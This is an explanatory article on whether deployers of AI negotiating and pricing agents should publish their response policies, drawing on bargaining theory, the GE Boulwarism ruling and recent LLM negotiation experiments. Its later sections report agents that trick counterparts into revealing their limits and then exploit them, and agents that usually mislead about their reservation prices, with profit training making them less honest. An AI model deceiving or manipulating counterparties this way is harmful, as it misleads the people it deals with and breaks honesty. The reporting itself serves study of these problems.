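# Publishing an AI agent's response policy before it negotiates or sets prices

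## What a published response policy is

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out steps toward a goal with little human supervision. Most agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, with tools that let it send messages, place orders or change prices. An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that uses it, and the counterparty is the person, firm or agent on the other side of a deal. A response policy is the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation, including how it responds to others. Negotiators usually keep such rules private. A deployer who publishes one lets others read it before the agent makes its first offer.

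Publishing an agent's response policy would let people who deal with the agent know beforehand how it will treat them, and complain if it behaves otherwise. But a bargainer who announces every concession tells the other side what to wait for. Whether the benefit outweighs the drawback depends on exactly what the deployer publishes, who reads it, and whether the agent keeps to it.

### Where agents already bargain and set prices

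Walmart has used software from Pactum since 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that human staff could not handle one by one, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). Pactum's own *Can AI Negotiate?* reports that the software can run up to 10,000 negotiations at once and that its fastest deal took 87 seconds. The client's team sets the agents' guardrails before any conversation starts, so part of a response policy already exists in writing for the client's own use.

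*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists other live uses. HappyRobot's agents negotiate carrier rates by phone and email for freight operators such as DHL and Ryder. Retailers run pricing systems from vendors like Revionics that change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. Tesla's Autobidder bids into the electricity market for a large battery in South Australia. The Walmart and freight agents still mostly negotiate with humans.

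Deals with AI agents on both sides are so far mostly experimental. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a one-week classified-ads marketplace that the AI company ran for its San Francisco staff, with its Claude models acting for both buyers and sellers. Claude interviewed the 69 participants beforehand about their target prices and preferred negotiating style, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026). In a September 2026 experiment, Anthropic's staff traded books through agents. Agents told to be tough did slightly better, while some of the more cooperative ones took books their users had ranked lower so that everyone got one, according to *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng).

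### The rule as a function

In a simple sale, a seller's agent offers one unit of a good that costs the seller 40. The buyer knows what the good is worth to them, but the seller knows only that this value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A party's reservation price is the worst price it would accept, which here is 40 for the seller and the full value for the buyer. If a buyer who values the good at 75 pays 60, the seller gains 20 and the buyer gains 15. There is a 40% chance that the buyer values the good below 40, in which case no price suits both. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) puts language models in much the same position. Depending on the trial, an agent's instructions give it either the other side's exact reservation price or only a range in which every value is equally likely.

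The seller's response policy takes two inputs. One is the situation *s*, meaning everything the agent knows about cost, stock, date and customer. The other is the history *h* of moves so far: the buyer's offers, refusals and claims, and rivals' prices where they matter. The output is the next action *a*, which may be an offer, an acceptance, a question or an exit:

*a* = π(*s*, *h*)

If the agent's behaviour is partly random, as a language model's usually is, the policy gives a probability for each possible action. A complete policy covers histories that may never occur. For example, it specifies how the agent responds to a buyer who offers 45, and to one who walks away and comes back a week later.

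Engineers often use the word "policy" for something narrower. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) defines a policy as a function that returns one of four verdicts on a proposed action (allow, deny, modify, or send for further approval), with any obligations attached. Such a rule could stop the seller's agent from going below 50, but a buyer who read it would still not know whether the agent opens at 60 or at 95.

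*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal bargaining agents, uses a rule that does fix the replies. Its simulated counterparty opens at a set figure, and after each rejection or counter-proposal it concedes a fixed fraction of the gap between its offer and its current limit. It accepts any proposal within that limit. The limit rises if the personal agent produces evidence that the rule recognises, such as a receipt within the return window, and rises again if the agent escalates the matter where an escalation route exists. From the fifth turn on, two wildly excessive proposals in a row end the talks. The rule determines every economic move and the wording only presents it, so anyone who had the rule could predict those moves. The benchmark uses this predictability to replay a negotiation with and without one indiscreet sentence and measure what the sentence cost.

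### Strategy, commitment and mechanism

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, treats a response policy as a strategy. A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If a seller will never move from a price of 60, the buyer's best response is to accept whenever the good is worth more than 60 to it. The best response changes to refusing once if the seller will lower the price after one refusal and the buyer loses nothing by waiting.

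A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Bargaining usually has many. Suppose both sides know the buyer's value is 80. If the seller asks for 60 and accepts nothing less, and the buyer will pay up to 60 and nothing more, neither can do better by changing alone. The same is true of 50 or 75, and Nash equilibrium alone gives no reason to expect one price rather than another.

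A party makes a commitment when it binds its future actions in a way that others can see and have reason to believe. If the buyer can see that the seller's agent cannot go below 75, the buyer must choose between 75 and no deal. Commitment can also help both sides. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites the inability to commit credibly as a key reason why rational parties sometimes miss cooperative outcomes, and names escrow payments and legal contracts among the existing remedies.

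Publishing a policy does not by itself commit the deployer to following it. If the deployer can change the policy at will, the buyer learns only what the deployer currently intends. A policy that the deployer cannot change is what economists call a mechanism, a fixed set of rules that turns participants' reports or actions into an outcome, as an auction turns bids into a winner and a price. The buyer then cannot change the rules through persuasion and can only choose among the outcomes they allow.

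### Prices, labels and explanations

A shop that displays a price of 60 discloses one output of its pricing rule. The customer does not learn how the shop would respond to an offer of 50 or to a rival cutting its price to 55. If the shop also states that no offer will change the price, it has published a response policy, because the customer then knows how it will reply to any offer.

Customers learn even less about an agent's conduct from a label. The European Union's AI Act, which Chan and colleagues mention, requires firms to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and some laws require a notice when an algorithm has used personal data to set a price. Buyers may become more careful after reading such a notice, but they cannot use it to predict any of the agent's counter-offers.

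A published response policy differs from an explanation given after a decision. The explanation covers only that decision and comes too late for the buyer to act on it. The person giving it already knows which reasons would look good, whereas a policy's author writes it before knowing who will complain.

### Forms a policy can take

The table gives an example of each form for the seller whose good costs 40. The figures are only illustrations.

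| Form | What the seller might publish | What a reader still cannot predict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | "The price is 60 and no offer changes it." | Nothing, while the promise holds |
| Price formula | "You pay 80% of what we estimate the good is worth to you." | The estimate |
| Price-matching promise | "The price is 60, or any rival's lower advertised price." | Which rival offers count |
| Concession schedule | "We open at 90 and after each refusal give up a quarter of the distance to 50." | When the talks end |
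| Plain-language strategy document | "Be friendly, start high, give discounts for fast payment, never sell at a loss." | Most of the actual figures |
| System prompt | The deployer's full standing instructions to the language model | How the model will apply them |
| Source code | The program that computes each offer | The data it reads, and the output of any model it calls |

Anyone can work through the concession schedule before the talks begin: 90, then 80, then 72.50, then about 66.90. The formula looks just as exact, yet Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows how much hangs on the estimate inside it. In Xie's model the seller promises to leave the buyer a share η of the good's value as the seller's agent estimates it, *m*ˢ. The buyer's agent demands a share σ of the value as it makes its own estimate, *m*ᴮ. They can trade only if

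(1 − η)*m*ˢ ≤ (1 − σ)*m*ᴮ

Suppose both shares are 20%, and the seller estimates the good's value at 80 while the buyer estimates it at 70. The seller's rule gives a price of 64, but the buyer will pay at most 56, so the deal fails even though both sides apply the same fairness rule. Proving that the seller followed its formula would not help, because the two sides disagree about what the good is worth.

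When an agent follows a prompt, its response policy depends on both the prompt and the model. Vaccaro and colleagues had 253 people write prompts for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents over such things as a chair, a tenancy and a job. Prompts that stressed warmth led to more deals, but agents with those prompts claimed less value in the deals that closed. The organisers combined every prompt with their own standard instructions. They also chose the model and its low randomness setting because agents had followed the prompts more closely that way in pilot runs. The same prompt could therefore produce a different policy on another model.

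### Four choices

Anyone publishing a policy has to decide how much detail to give. The most detailed option is a full concession schedule. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying corporate agents, is less strict. Its contracts define a class of acceptable outcomes, including abstaining and escalating, and the agent may produce any of them. Using this approach, the seller might publish that every offer will be between 50 and 90 and that no offer will exceed the previous one to the same customer. An agent can easily follow this policy and an outsider can check it, but it would also let the agent charge one customer 55 and the next 85.

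A policy can be published to different audiences. A counterparty wants to read it to plan, and a regulator wants to judge it. Publishing it to everyone also shows it to the seller's competitors, who may use a pricing rule for other purposes. A middle option is to make some information public and restrict the rest. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design for dealings between agents and businesses, keeps the evidence about a deal in a restricted channel, separate from what anyone can look up.

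How far in advance a policy must be published depends partly on who has to read it. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), a nuclear-licensing case study, has agents declare a versioned profile at first contact and break off if the profiles are incompatible. A few seconds may be enough for software, but a person needs longer. The order of events matters more than the amount of notice. In Xie's model, both principals fix their agents' mandates before either agent learns anything about the value of the good. A seller who could publish after looking up the buyer could write a policy for that buyer alone.

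A published policy also needs a version number and a rule for negotiations already under way, because the policy can change during them. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a company that cuts its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 in the middle of a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

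The last choice is how binding to make the policy. A deployer can offer a statement of intent, a contract term with a remedy for breach, or a technical control. *From Conversations to Commitments* proposes one such control, a gateway through which an agent must pass to sign any commercial record. Chan and colleagues point out that devices that work by altering the agent itself have a weakness, because the user can switch the agent off. Tight binding is also risky when circumstances change. If the seller's cost jumps from 40 to 80, a firm promise to sell at 60 means a loss on every unit.

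### The case from accountability

The argument for publication is more about accountability for what an agent does than about profit. A counterparty who has read the policy can prepare or go elsewhere. Publication also sets a standard for the agent's conduct before it acts. Without one, a dispute over what the agent did becomes a dispute over what it should have done, and the deployer can decide the answer afterwards.

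That second point matters more for AI agents than for ordinary staff, because an agent's actions can differ from its instructions without anyone intending it. Reid and colleagues observe that a principal may have committed to fair dealing, but whether the commitment holds depends on how the agent interprets it while bargaining. If the published policy rules out inventing rival bids, an agent that invents one has departed from the policy, whatever the deployer intended.

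If an agent departs from its published policy, someone else must answer for it, because nobody can sanction the agent itself, as Reid and colleagues note. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which links an agent to a legal person such as a company. An intermediary could keep that legal person's name private and release it if a counterparty has grounds for legal action.

In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that disclosure works only for consumers who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative to switch to. They would rather impose a duty of loyalty on those who build and deploy agents for consumers. Their objection is strong against a long document addressed to shoppers, but weaker when the reader is a regulator or a buyer's own agent that can parse the document easily.

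A standard can do harm if nobody checks that it is met. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without.

### Proposals for declaring a policy first

Several recent designs would have agents make declarations before they deal, but these mostly cover limits on conduct and seldom replies to offers. The most explicit is TrustTrack, a protocol proposed as a blueprint in *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025). Before working with others, an agent discloses a signed, machine-readable document of its constraints, which cover data it may not touch, legal rules, rate limits and the permissions that go with its role. A hash of the document, a short code computed from its text, is stored on a blockchain so that any later alteration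 can be detected. Every entry in the agent's activity log refers to that hash, so an auditor can compare the agent's conduct with its declaration. In the running example, the buyer might learn from the declaration that the seller's agent may not use health data, but not how it would reply to an offer of 50.

Reid and colleagues consider groups of organisations whose agents interact under shared rules. An "agreement layer" binds members to obligations, which can include conditions on how they configure their agents, standards for bargaining conduct, and procedures for disputes and liability. A technical layer beneath it can supply enforceable promises and proofs of single facts, such as proof that a buyer has sufficient funds without revealing the account balance. They write that on the open internet, where no such agreement exists, nobody can compel disclosure and counterparties can rarely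 verify it.

*From Conversations to Commitments* has the parties settle identities, payment terms and the contractual meaning of a confirmation before trading. Each agent's delegation then states its permitted actions, counterparties and exposure limits. In October 2026, 凤凰网 relayed a Financial Times report, citing people the newspaper had interviewed, that Anthropic has been studying "negotiation norms" for dealings between models. It has also explored a document that the user signs to confirm the agent's task and the rules it must obey, according to the same report. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would have agent providers register with the Federal Trade Commission, which would keep a list of those meeting baseline privacy and security standards. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe it as a discussion draft with uncertain prospects.

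## What a seller or negotiator gains by committing in public

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that a bargainer can do better by giving up the freedom to change his mind than by keeping it, provided the other side knows he has given it up. His example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Merely saying "$16,000 and no more" is unlikely to persuade the seller, who may guess that the buyer would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse it. A seller who would rather have $16,000 than no sale does best to accept.

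Schelling also described something close to a published response policy. A bargainer can send an agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change, and show the other side both the instructions and that they are hard to change. If a board authorises its agent to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the seller gains nothing by arguing for more. A deployer could do the same with software, but the counterparty would have to believe that nobody will rewrite the policy during the talks.

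A party's reputation may bind it when no contract does, but only if other people can see both its opening position and the final outcome. A deployer that publishes its policy but keeps its deals confidential has committed itself to very little, because nobody can tell when its agent gives way. Reputation also binds a party more tightly if it has many other negotiations in which people would cite a concession, so a company whose agents run thousands of negotiations has more to lose from one known exception than a supplier with a single contract.

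The wording affects how firm a commitment looks. Schelling doubted that anyone could commit convincingly to a wage rise of an odd number of cents, because a slightly different number would do as well. A cost-of-living rule that produces the same number is easier to defend. Vague terms make a commitment look weaker, because the other side can argue that a concession would be consistent with them. If a seller's agent has orders to "never sell at a loss," for example, the buyer can dispute what counts as a loss.

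If both sides commit, they may fail to reach a deal. Suppose the buyer binds himself to pay at most $16,000 and the seller, before learning of this, binds herself to take at least $19,000. They cannot trade, though both would have preferred any price in between to no deal. Two deployers who publish rigid policies at the same time run this risk, unless each makes its policy conditional on the other's.

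### A game in which commitment pays

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used the following game in a 2006 paper on computing the best strategy to commit to. The leader chooses a row and the follower a column. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the two choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, which gives it 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left. This outcome gives the leader 2 and is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

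If the leader commits to Down before the follower moves, the follower's best response is Right, and the leader gets 3. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, analyses the same game with each of the leader's payoffs lower by 1, and notes that announcing Down without being bound to it would not work. The leader would always want to switch back to Up for the extra unit, so the follower would ignore the announcement and play Left.

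The leader can do better still by committing to probabilities. If the leader plays Up with probability *p*, the follower can expect *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, and so chooses Right whenever *p* is below one half. The leader's expected payoff is then

4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*

With *p* at 49% this comes to 3.49. At 50% the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. The leader has to publish the odds but keep the result of the draw secret. A leader who made the draw first and then committed openly to the result would get 2 half the time and 3 the other half, for an average of 2.5.

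Conitzer's general method for finding the best mix takes each possible reply in turn and finds the mix that gives the leader the highest payoff while keeping that reply the follower's best. For Left to be the follower's best reply, *p* must be at least one half, and the leader gets at most 2. For Right, *p* can be at most one half, and the leader gets up to 3.5. A computer can solve these problems quickly even in large two-player games, whereas Conitzer knew of no fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium. A deployer who can commit may therefore have an easier calculation as well as a higher payoff.

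Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study a leader who can also promise payments that depend on the outcome, much as a seller promises a rebate. They found fast methods for finding the best commitment in some classes of game and proved that the problem is computationally hard in others. In the game above, payments do not help. The leader could commit to Up and pay the follower 1 for choosing Right, but would keep only 3.

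Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in two-player games a leader does at least as well by committing as by choosing at the same time as the follower. The leader must be free to commit to any mix of actions, and the follower must always choose a best reply. Because a game can have several equilibria, they compare the ranges of the leader's equilibrium payoffs. Both the lowest and the highest payoffs are at least as high with commitment as without it.

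"At least as well" can mean no gain. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who openly commits to Rock will lose to Paper, and one who commits to choosing each move with equal probability will break even on average, as they would without committing. Conitzer points out that committing brings no gain in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The theorem compares committing first with choosing simultaneously, so a player might do even better by waiting and responding to the other side's choice. Von Stengel and Zamir report that most of the conclusions fail with three or more players, so the theorem doesn't cover a seller whose policy reaches rivals as well as customers.

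### The best firm price

Take again the seller whose good costs 40, facing a buyer whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller publishes a single price *p* and will consider no other. The buyer accepts if the good is worth more than *p* to them, so the seller's expected profit is

(*p* − 40) × (100 − *p*)/100

At a price of 60, the seller earns 20 in 40% of cases, or 8 on average. At 80, the seller earns 40 in 20% of cases, which also averages 8. The best price is 70, where the seller earns 30 in 30% of cases, or 9 on average.

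Haggling doesn't help the seller here, because buyers who expect a lower price may wait for it. Suppose the seller opens at 80 and drops to 60 after a refusal. If every buyer with a value above 80 took the first price and everyone between 60 and 80 took the second, the seller would average 12. But a buyer who knows the rule and loses nothing by waiting will hold out for 60, so the average is only 8. The seller could make waiting risky by offering the lower price only one time in three. A buyer with value *v* then takes the first price only if *v* − 80 is at least (*v* − 60)/3, so only if *v* is at least 90. Those buyers contribute 4 to the seller's average and the buyers who wait contribute 2, for a total of 6.

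*Optimal Selling Strategies* (Riley and Zeckhauser, 1983) proves that no sequence of offers, counter-offers and random refusals that a seller could commit to beats the best firm price. Under any such scheme, a buyer with value *v* who responds as well as possible gets the good with some probability *H*(*v*), which never falls as *v* rises. High-value buyers can always act like low-value ones, so the more often the scheme sells to low-value buyers, the more of the gain the seller must leave to high-value buyers to stop them from imitating.

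When the seller's revenue takes account of this, a sale to a buyer with value *v* contributes *v* − (100 − *v*) in the running example. The subtracted part is what the seller gives up to buyers with higher values. After the cost of 40, the expected profit is the average over all values of

*H*(*v*) × (2*v* − 140)

The second factor is negative below 70 and positive above it, so the seller wants to sell to every buyer above 70 and none below. A firm price of 70 does that. Haggling costs the seller money by selling to some buyers below 70 or losing some above it.

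The proof assumes that the seller can commit to any strategy and tells each buyer about it. It also assumes that buyers care only about their average gain and lose nothing by staying for another offer. In *When to Haggle* (2001), Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser showed that the result can reverse when buyers dislike risk. The seller should then make an opening offer and, if the buyer refuses, only sometimes make a second, because a cautious buyer who values the good highly will pay extra to avoid losing it. Riley and Zeckhauser found another exception when there are few buyers and the seller can call back one who has left. In one of their examples, with two buyers, calling back raised expected profit by about 7%.

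Holding firm is harder than choosing the price, because a buyer who refuses 70 has revealed that the good is worth less than 70 to them. The seller's best price for that buyer is 55, which would bring in about 3.2 on average, while holding firm brings in nothing. The seller faces the same temptation after every refusal, and once buyers expect the cut, even one who values the good at 90 will refuse 70. Riley and Zeckhauser admit in a footnote that the ideal for vendors "who can get away with it" is to proclaim a fixed price and bend it when they would otherwise lose the sale. They had noticed this flexibility in big-city hotel prices.

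### Why mechanism design starts from announced rules

Riley and Zeckhauser treat a selling strategy as a mechanism that gets buyers to reveal their reservation prices. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules produce a desired outcome, usually assumes that participants know the rules. The designer has to predict how participants will respond, and participants can choose a best response only to rules they know or have guessed correctly.

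Suppose the seller's agent asks the buyer to state a value and promises to sell at 70 if that value is 70 or more, and otherwise not to sell. A buyer who values the good at 60 but claims 80 would pay 70 and lose 10, while one who values it at 80 but claims 60 would miss a gain of 10. No buyer can gain by lying, so the mechanism is incentive compatible.

Buyers have less reason to answer truthfully if the seller can change the rule after hearing their answers. A buyer who admits to a value of 95 might then face a price of 90. Buyers who expect this will understate their values, so the seller can't rely on what they say. Announcing the rule tells buyers how their answers affect the price, and committing to it lets them answer truthfully without ending up worse off.

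Riley and Zeckhauser also describe how a seller could use a known rule to learn how much a buyer values an item. After the buyer refuses the seller's price, the seller asks for an offer *m* and promises to accept it with a small probability proportional to *m*. If the buyer values the item at *v*, the buyer's expected gain is proportional to *m*(*v* − *m*), which is highest when *m* is half of *v*. An offer of 30 therefore reveals a value of 60, and the seller can make the chance of acceptance so small that it expects to lose almost nothing by asking. Riley and Zeckhauser call the scheme mainly "a theoretical nicety" and suspect that many buyers would refuse to take part. It works only if the buyer knows the odds and trusts the seller to apply them. The buyer might not need to read the whole rule if the seller could prove its relevant properties while keeping the rest hidden.

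### When the gain disappears

The economist Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that the leader can lose its advantage if the follower sees the commitment imperfectly. In the game above, suppose the follower learns the leader's action from a report that is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader has chosen Down will treat a report of Up as a mistake and play Right anyway. But then the leader can switch to Up and get 4, so committing to Down for certain is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is the original one, where the leader gets 2.

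Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens showed in 1997 that there is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise and the leader keeps nearly all of the advantage. In this game, the leader plays Down 99% of the time, the follower answers a report of Up with Right slightly less than half the time, and the leader averages about 2.99. The worse equilibrium still exists, so a leader cannot count on this result.

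Everyone can read the same published policy, but the rule the agent actually follows is harder to observe. If an agent whose published policy is to hold firm gives way once, a counterparty may be unable to tell whether the language model failed to follow its instructions or the deployer changed them.

A secret change of instructions undermines commitment more directly. In a 1991 paper, Michael Katz studied principal-agent contracts that the other player cannot see. In the simplest case, such a contract has no value as a commitment. Suppose the leader publishes an instruction to play Down but can privately replace it with Up. If the follower believed the published instruction, the leader would switch to Up and get 4. The follower expects this and plays Left, so the leader is back to 2.

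Even a genuine contract may not last. Schelling noticed that the seller of the house could offer the third party to the bet a modest sum to cancel it. If the third party refuses, the seller can threaten to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The buyer can make this harder by betting with many people. Similarly, a deployer could quietly negotiate a release from a promise to one trading platform, but would find it much harder to get released from a promise to every customer.

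When commitment works, the gain may come at the counterparty's expense. In the game, the follower gets 1 both in the original equilibrium and when the leader commits to Down, but averages only 0.5 under the even mix. Publishing a firm price lets the buyer know what to expect, but does not make the price fair. In the running example, the firm price of 70 gives the seller 9 on average and the buyer 4.5, whereas the buyer would average 18 if the seller sold at cost. The firm price also prevents sales to buyers with values between 40 and 70, which are half of the sales that could have benefited both sides. A buyer who could commit first would offer barely more than 40 and take almost the whole gain.

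### General Electric's firm offer

General Electric (GE) tried public commitment on a large scale in its dealings with unions. After a strike in 1946 forced it into a settlement that it later called a "debacle", the company adopted an approach that became known as Boulwarism, after its vice president Lemuel Boulware. Managers first asked employees what they wanted. GE then researched the cost and effect of possible benefits, prepared a complete offer, and advertised it to employees and the public as fair and firm. The company said it would change the offer if a union pointed out facts that GE had missed, but not merely because the union disagreed or threatened to strike.

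In 1960 GE negotiated in this way with the International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers, which represented about 70,000 of its employees. When GE informally revealed its offer on August 29, the union asked it to delay publicizing the offer until the two sides had discussed changes. GE published it the next day. A month later, shortly before the contract ran out, the union proposed moving some of the money on offer into unemployment benefits, at no extra cost to the company. GE's chief negotiator replied that "we would look ridiculous to change it at this late date". The union went on strike and gave in after three weeks.

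The National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the duty of employers and unions to bargain in good faith, ruled against GE in 1964. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling five years later. Judge Kaufman's majority opinion, *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* (1969), limited what the court condemned. An employer may make its best offer first, tell its employees about it and decline to make concessions, but it may not combine take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with so much publicity about its firmness that it is "unable to alter a position once taken".

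GE had therefore broken the law by using publicity to make itself unable to concede, which Schelling had described as a source of strength. Kaufman also rejected the idea that employers could avoid the duty by delegating. An employer who goes on a long holiday and leaves a negotiator with orders not to change position is in the same position as one who stays and gives that order every day. An employer could hardly defend an AI agent with fixed instructions by saying the agent had no authority to concede.

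The court also found more specific violations. GE had bypassed the union's national negotiators to make offers to local branches, and had proposed an insurance plan that it was unwilling to bargain over. It had also publicised its offer heavily while refusing to give the union the figures to assess it. GE's negotiator answered "Somewhere between zero and 100 per cent" when asked how many employees would have benefited from one proposal.

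The judges disagreed about the publicity. Judge Waterman, who joined the majority, thought that GE could make a firm offer and stand by it, but could not advertise firmness itself as a policy. Judge Friendly dissented on this point, arguing that a union commits itself just as firmly when it wins a good contract from one employer and announces that it will take no less from the next, and that nobody had thought that illegal. Friendly also cited changes that GE had made after presenting its offer, such as an improvement to its insurance plan, as evidence that it could still make concessions. The ruling rests on a duty that US labour law imposes on employers and unions, so it does not stop an ordinary shop from publishing a price and refusing to haggle.

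## What the other side can do with a policy it has read

A buyer can do little to exploit a firm price as long as the seller sticks to it. Most negotiating policies contain more, such as the lowest offer the agent will accept or the facts about a customer that earn a discount, and a buyer who has read the policy can use that information.

### A published floor becomes the price

Suppose the seller whose good costs 40 publishes a policy under which its agent accepts any offer of 50 or more. A buyer who has read the policy offers exactly 50 if the good is worth more than that to them, and otherwise makes no offer. The seller earns 10 from half of all buyers, an average of 5 per buyer, compared with 9 at the firm price of 70. The buyer's average gain rises from 4.5 to 12.5.

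Publishing the floor costs the seller money but raises the two sides' combined gain from 13.5 to 17.5. The 30% of buyers with values above 70 would have bought anyway and now pay 20 less, which moves an average of 6 from the seller to the buyers. The increase of 4 comes from sales to buyers with values between 50 and 70, who would not have bought at the firm price. The seller and these buyers split it equally.

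This benefit lasts only while the floor stays at 50. A seller who knows that buyers will read the floor does better by raising it to 70, and the total then falls back to 13.5. A law that made every seller publish its floor might therefore lead to firm prices rather than cheaper deals.

Publishing the earlier concession schedule (90, 80, 72.50 and so on towards 50) also costs the seller money. A buyer who loses nothing by refusing, as may be true of a software agent, waits until the price is almost 50. If each refusal takes time and trouble worth 2 to the buyer, the buyer does best to refuse six times and pay about 57, because a seventh refusal would save less than 2. Six refusals add 12 to what the buyer gives up, so only buyers with values above about 69 take part. On average, the seller makes about 5.3, and the refusals use up about 3.7 that neither side gets.

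Even a secret reserve price can leak. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, retell how Goethe tried to discover what his publisher would pay for the rights to a poem. Goethe left a secret reserve price with his lawyer. If the publisher bid at least that much, he would pay the reserve price. The lawyer told the publisher the figure, so the publisher could bid exactly that. The leak did not lower Goethe's fee, since the publisher would have paid the reserve price anyway, but it kept Goethe from learning how much more he might have asked for. In an ordinary negotiation, the buyer's offer helps set the price, so a leak would also have cost Goethe money.

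A seller can avoid most of this loss by publishing the limits that protect the buyer and keeping its agent's price floor private. The seller might promise that the agent will never ask for more than 90, never use health data or a home address to set a price, and never invent a rival bid. A buyer can't work out from these promises how low the agent will go. A buyer who is quoted 95 has clear grounds for complaint, and a regulator can ask to see the floor in confidence.

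### Hidden limits in AI negotiations

If a language model's instructions include its floor, the other side may be able to extract it. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, every agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and negotiated against every other agent. The agent that claimed the most value tricked its counterparts into revealing their bargaining positions, then pressed them whenever they offered worse terms than they had revealed. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4% of agents for satisfaction. These ratings came from other agents but correlated moderately with ratings from humans.

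The overall winner was prompted to analyse its goals, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating, with safeguards to keep counterparts from seeing the analysis. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for counterpart satisfaction. The competition did not test the secrecy separately from the preparation, so either could explain the result.

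Knowing the other side's limit, or reservation price, helps a negotiator only if it can exploit that knowledge, and off-the-shelf language models do this badly. *Used Car Salesbots?* tested five models, each bargaining against a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and named a price at the same time. Once the buyer's bid met or exceeded the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. Each model completed 320 negotiations, 80 in each of four conditions: both agents knew the other's reservation price, only the buyer did, only the seller did, or neither did.

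In all five models, the agent who alone knew the other's limit got less than half of the gain from trade, although game theory predicts that such an agent can take most of it. The buyer got between 58% and 70% of the gain when only the seller knew the other's limit, and the seller got between 62% and 68% when only the buyer did.

The most useful comparison for a deployer thinking of publishing its floor is between the negotiations where neither side knew the other's limit and those where only the buyer knew the seller's limit. The table gives the seller's average share of the available gain, counting failed negotiations as zero.

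| Model | Neither knows the other's limit | Only the buyer knows the seller's floor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 64% |

With every model, the seller did better when the buyer knew the seller's lowest acceptable price. According to the paper, this happened because the informed buyer made concessions towards the uninformed seller's ambitious opening price.

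A deployer would be unwise to count on this, because training can teach a buyer to exploit what it knows. The same researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise the buyer's gain in negotiations where only the buyer knew the other side's limit. Against an untrained seller, training raised the buyer's share in that condition by 34 or 37 percentage points, depending on the training method, but by only 14 or 10 points when neither side knew the other's limit. Some of the difference may arise because the model had practised only in the first condition.

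The study also had another language model score how honest each agent was about its own reservation price. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being fully helpful even against the agent's own interest. When only one agent knew the other's reservation price, the informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so they usually misled their counterparts. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, averaging 2.3 to 2.7 on a credulity scale where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to believe them.

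Training for profit lowered the honesty score by 0.35 for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers. After one training run, the seller's average price was above the buyer's reservation price, so the buyer lost money by agreeing. When one model was trained to play both roles against itself, the two sides made fewer deals and their combined gain fell by up to 14% of what was available. A deployer who keeps its floor secret and trains its agent for profit should therefore expect the agent to misstate that floor. The published policy can forbid this without revealing the floor.

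### Working back from a price to a cost

A price can also reveal the information that the seller used to calculate it. The calculation that gave a best firm price of 70 gives, for any cost *c* up to 100,

*p* = (100 + *c*)/2

A buyer who knows what the seller believes about buyers can reverse the calculation to get *c* = 2*p* − 100. A price of 70 means the cost is 40, and if the price later rises to 75, the cost has risen to 50. Canetti and colleagues describe this inference and add that the rules of a more complicated sale may reveal how much stock the seller has, how much it can produce, or whether it is trying to maximise revenue.

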